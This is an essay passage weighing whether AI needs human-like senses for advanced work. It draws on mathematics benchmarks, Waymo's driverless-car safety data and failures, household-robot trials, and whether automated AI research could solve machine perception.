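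Evidence on AI research is thinner. OpenAI reports that Astra completed 40.9 per cent of its internal data science tasks, up from 30.5 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but data science is only part of research and outsiders can't inspect the tasks. AlphaEvolve, an earlier system that writes programs and keeps the ones that test best, has a clearer practical result. In 2025 Google DeepMind said the system had made a key calculation in training its Gemini models 23 per cent faster and cut their total training time by 1 per cent. These are also a company's own figures, but they show a system improving how AI models are built without needing to see or touch anything.

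Astra trained on images, so sight may have helped it with mathematics. A text-only system is a cleaner test. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in November 2025 that its text-only model DeepSeekMath-V2 had solved five of the six problems in that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, including one in geometry. That is enough for a gold medal. On the 2024 Putnam competition, for university students, it scored 118 out of 120, while the best human contestant scored 90. The company arranged the grading itself and gave the model a great deal of computing power. But if the grading is roughly right, a system can reason about circles and tangents at the level of the world's best students without ever receiving a picture.

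Mathematics and programming suit such systems because people write down almost everything that a problem requires, and a program can often check the answer by verifying a proof or running tests on code. A model can therefore practise on millions of problems and learn from its mistakes. Narayanan suggests that legal reasoning may improve more slowly because nobody can give immediate, accurate feedback on millions of legal arguments. By that account, better vision wouldn't help machines much with law.

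These results refute the idea that a mind needs human-like senses before it can do difficult abstract work. They don't extend to all human work, because the tests cover only what can be done on a computer, and systems can't yet do all of that either. Astra scored only 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench, which OpenAI lists under professional work. It scored 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, where a model operates ordinary software by looking at the screen, taking about 40 minutes per task. A text-only system would need someone to convert the screen into words first. A system's ability to prove a theorem about primes also doesn't show whether it would notice that a client is upset.

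### Driverless cars

Left turns across traffic are now routine for Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. In March 2026 it was giving 500,000 paid rides a week, ten times as many as in May 2024 (Liberal.gr, *Waymo*). With a fleet of about 3,000 cars, that is about 24 rides per car per day. By September it had opened to riders in 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). In mid-October it let anyone with its app hail a ride in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa (Waymo, 2026). Later that month it announced nearly 250 square miles of new coverage in five areas, including Los Angeles and Nashville (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

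Waymo's safety record is strong. The company compared its cars with human drivers over more than 270 million miles in five metropolitan areas, up to June 2026. Its cars had 841 fewer crashes that caused an injury than human drivers would have had, or 82 per cent fewer, including crashes that were the other driver's fault. They had 95 per cent fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death. An earlier Waymo study, which the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention* accepted, covered 56.7 million miles and found 92 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 82 per cent fewer that injured cyclists. These figures are the most relevant to perception, since pedestrians and cyclists are small and can change direction suddenly.

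Waymo did all of these analyses itself, although Quartz (2026) reports that the research has passed peer review and that the company sends its crash data to federal authorities. Analysts point out that the cars drive only on urban roads Waymo has already mapped. Waymo's comparison uses human crash rates on surface streets, so it doesn't establish how the cars would do on freeways. Deaths are too rare to compare reliably, because at the American rate of about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, only about three would be expected if humans had driven the whole distance.

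Besides cameras, Waymo's cars have radar and lidar, which measures distance by timing laser pulses. Lidar largely removes the need to judge depth from a flat picture, which general-purpose models do badly. These models are also worse than people at interpreting traffic. Rasheed and colleagues report that Astra scored 80.8 per cent on questions about driving scenes, while people scored 88.1. Waymo succeeded with a specialised system, detailed maps and some senses that no human has, so its cars are evidence that a machine can do a perceptual job without human breadth of perception.

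People still help the cars. Brooks's *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, a review from the summer of 2026, describes three groups of helpers. Customer agents take calls from passengers. Remote staff can give a car commands, for example to ignore a traffic light that has lost power. Gig workers go out to fix problems such as a door that a passenger left open, for around $20 a time. The safety figures therefore describe cars with human support. But remote staff mostly answer questions and give instructions, which is too slow for avoiding a child who runs into the road, so the car has to detect the child itself.

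A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 showed the limits of this arrangement. A car is supposed to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. Waymo said afterwards that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day but sometimes asked a person to confirm the safest choice, and the requests came in faster than staff could answer them. Brooks (2026) reports in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* that stationary cars blocked many busy junctions. Waymo's solution was to send its cars information about power cuts so that they could be more decisive.

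The cars evidently detected that the traffic lights were dark, since they sent requests to staff, so the failure wasn't mainly one of sight. A person would also notice that the shops were dark and conclude that the power was out across the district. Current models often miss this kind of inference from a scene. Without it, the cars relied on staff, and traffic jammed because there were too few staff to respond. A car with an open door has a simpler problem, because it may detect that the door is open but has no hand to close it.

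Other problems are harder to classify. Brooks says that Waymo withdrew from freeways in May 2026 after several safety incidents, and that its cars contributed to jams lasting hours in San Francisco on 4 July. Liberal.gr reports that federal agencies have investigated how the cars behave around school buses. A car that passes a stopped school bus may have misunderstood the rule, wrongly predicted what the bus would do, or missed the stop sign on the bus's side, and better sensors would fix only the last of these problems.

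Brooks predicted in 2018 that driverless taxis wouldn't reach 50 of the 100 biggest American cities before 2028. He still expects to be right, even after relaxing his definition to allow remote help. He grades his own forecasts, so his definitions are worth checking, but the current city count supports this one. Waymo would have to more than triple its 14 cities within about a year to prove him wrong.

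### Robots for homes and factories

Factories around the world use more than four million industrial robots. Most repeat a programmed movement and need very little perception, because the parts they handle are always placed in the same position. Objects in a home are not arranged this way, so a robot working there needs to perceive more.

Brooks says that nobody has demonstrated, even in a laboratory, a robot that can get around almost any American home, with its steps, clutter and narrow gaps between furniture. He thinks the homes in promotional videos are film sets with wide, clear paths. He also has not seen a robot reliably help an elderly person out of bed or onto a toilet. His scepticism draws on experience, since a company he founded has put 55 million cleaning robots into homes. He also has a commercial interest, because his current company sells warehouse robots that compete with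 humanoids for attention.

Developers report more success. In 2025 the company Physical Intelligence tested its π0.5 model in kitchens and bedrooms that hadn't appeared in its training data. The robot put dishes in a sink and clothes in a laundry basket, often completing several stages of a task. But the company gave credit for partial progress, so its averages don't measure how often the robot finished the job. When researchers at the University of Pennsylvania tried the company's earlier model, π0, without further training, it succeeded at simple tasks about 20 to 50 per cent of the time. In the BEHAVIOR challenge, which covers 50 household tasks in simulation, the 2025 winner scored 26 per cent, even with credit for partly finished tasks. All three results are old for this field, and newer robots may well do better.

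The Pennsylvania trials also suggest why the robot failed. It sometimes didn't lift an object high enough to clear the rim of a container, which is at least partly a failure to judge height by sight. At other times it stopped in the middle of a task. The model had no memory of what it had just done, so a pause could last indefinitely, and adding cameras wouldn't have fixed that.

Hardware faults such as overheating motors or worn hands can't explain the 26 per cent score on BEHAVIOR, because the robot was simulated. On a real robot, researchers can test the hardware by having a person operate it remotely, seeing only what its cameras show. If the person can do the job, the hardware and cameras are good enough and the fault is in the software; if not, the robot needs better hands or sensors. People operating the cheap two-armed ALOHA robot could thread a cable tie without any sense of touch,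 so existing hardware is already good enough for a good deal of household work.

Brooks's main concern is dexterity. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), he argues that the billions companies may spend on training humanoid robots won't give them skilled hands. Many of the companies plan to train on videos of people working, which don't record what the fingers feel. In his January 2026 scorecard, he predicts that robot hands in use will remain "pathetic" compared with human hands beyond 2036. He also expects walking humanoids to stay too dangerous to be near people unless engineers invent new kinds of mechanisms, but that is a hardware problem, not one of intelligence. ALOHA is some evidence against his view on touch, since it learned a few delicate tasks using only cameras, but it learned each task from demonstrations of that task.

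Reliability is a separate obstacle. A robot that handles 99 out of 100 dishes safely has impressive perception and dexterity, but in a household that uses 30 dishes a day, it would break about two a week. General-purpose models are less reliable than this when they control movement. Rasheed and colleagues measured a 78 per cent success rate for Astra on a navigation test, and no other model did better.

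### Could AI researchers solve perception?

Erdil forecasts that AI research will be among the earlier jobs to be automated and dexterous work among the later ones. If machines become good at research before they become good at seeing, they might work out how to see. The claim that human-level intelligence requires broad senses would then matter much less in practice, because a system could reach a high level without them and acquire them afterwards.

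Some failures of vision are software problems that need no new data. For example, a language model may miscount objects even though the image encoder has kept the information needed to count them. The simple change of enlarging images before encoding them has already helped a good deal. An automated researcher could try thousands of such changes, since recorded images already exist and a test takes minutes. The breakthrough of 2012 was similar, combining ideas from the 1980s with faster chips.

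The brain is another reason for optimism. Erdil estimates that it performs between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁶ operations a second, or 10²³ to 10²⁵ over the roughly one billion seconds before a person turns 30. He says leading AI systems already use more computing than that, and far more data. The human genome is also much too small to specify the brain's 100 trillion connections, so evolution can't have stored a billion years of experience in it directly, and what people inherit must be mostly a good way of learning. A machine that discovered an equally efficient method could learn to see and handle things from much less experience than robots need today.

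The objection is that physical experience arrives slowly. At an average of 15 miles an hour, Waymo's 270 million miles took 18 million hours, more than a thousand times as long as a four-year-old has been awake, yet its cars still send requests for help. An event that happens once every million miles has occurred only about 270 times, and engineers can't speed up traffic to see more of them.

Experiments on robots are also slow, whereas a program may check a proof in seconds. Suppose an automated researcher has an idea that raises a robot's success rate from 90 to 93 per cent. To have a good chance of detecting the improvement, it would need about 1,350 trials of each version. If each trial lasts ten minutes, the comparison takes 450 hours, or nearly 19 days for one robot running continuously. A hundred robots could finish in under five hours, but someone would have to buy them, repair them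 and reset the setup after each trial.

Simulation avoids much of this delay, though a robot may learn to exploit errors in the simulator, especially in how it models contact and soft materials. The variety of training locations may also matter more than the hours of training. Recording in 100 locations is expensive but feasible, and Physical Intelligence found that training in about that many brought its robot close to the performance of one that had trained in the test homes.

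The objection is much weaker for sight than for touch. The internet already holds more video than any person could watch, and a system could train on it without a robot. There is no such archive for touch, and better robot hands have to be manufactured, however quickly a machine can design them. So far no system has made a major advance in machine perception on its own.
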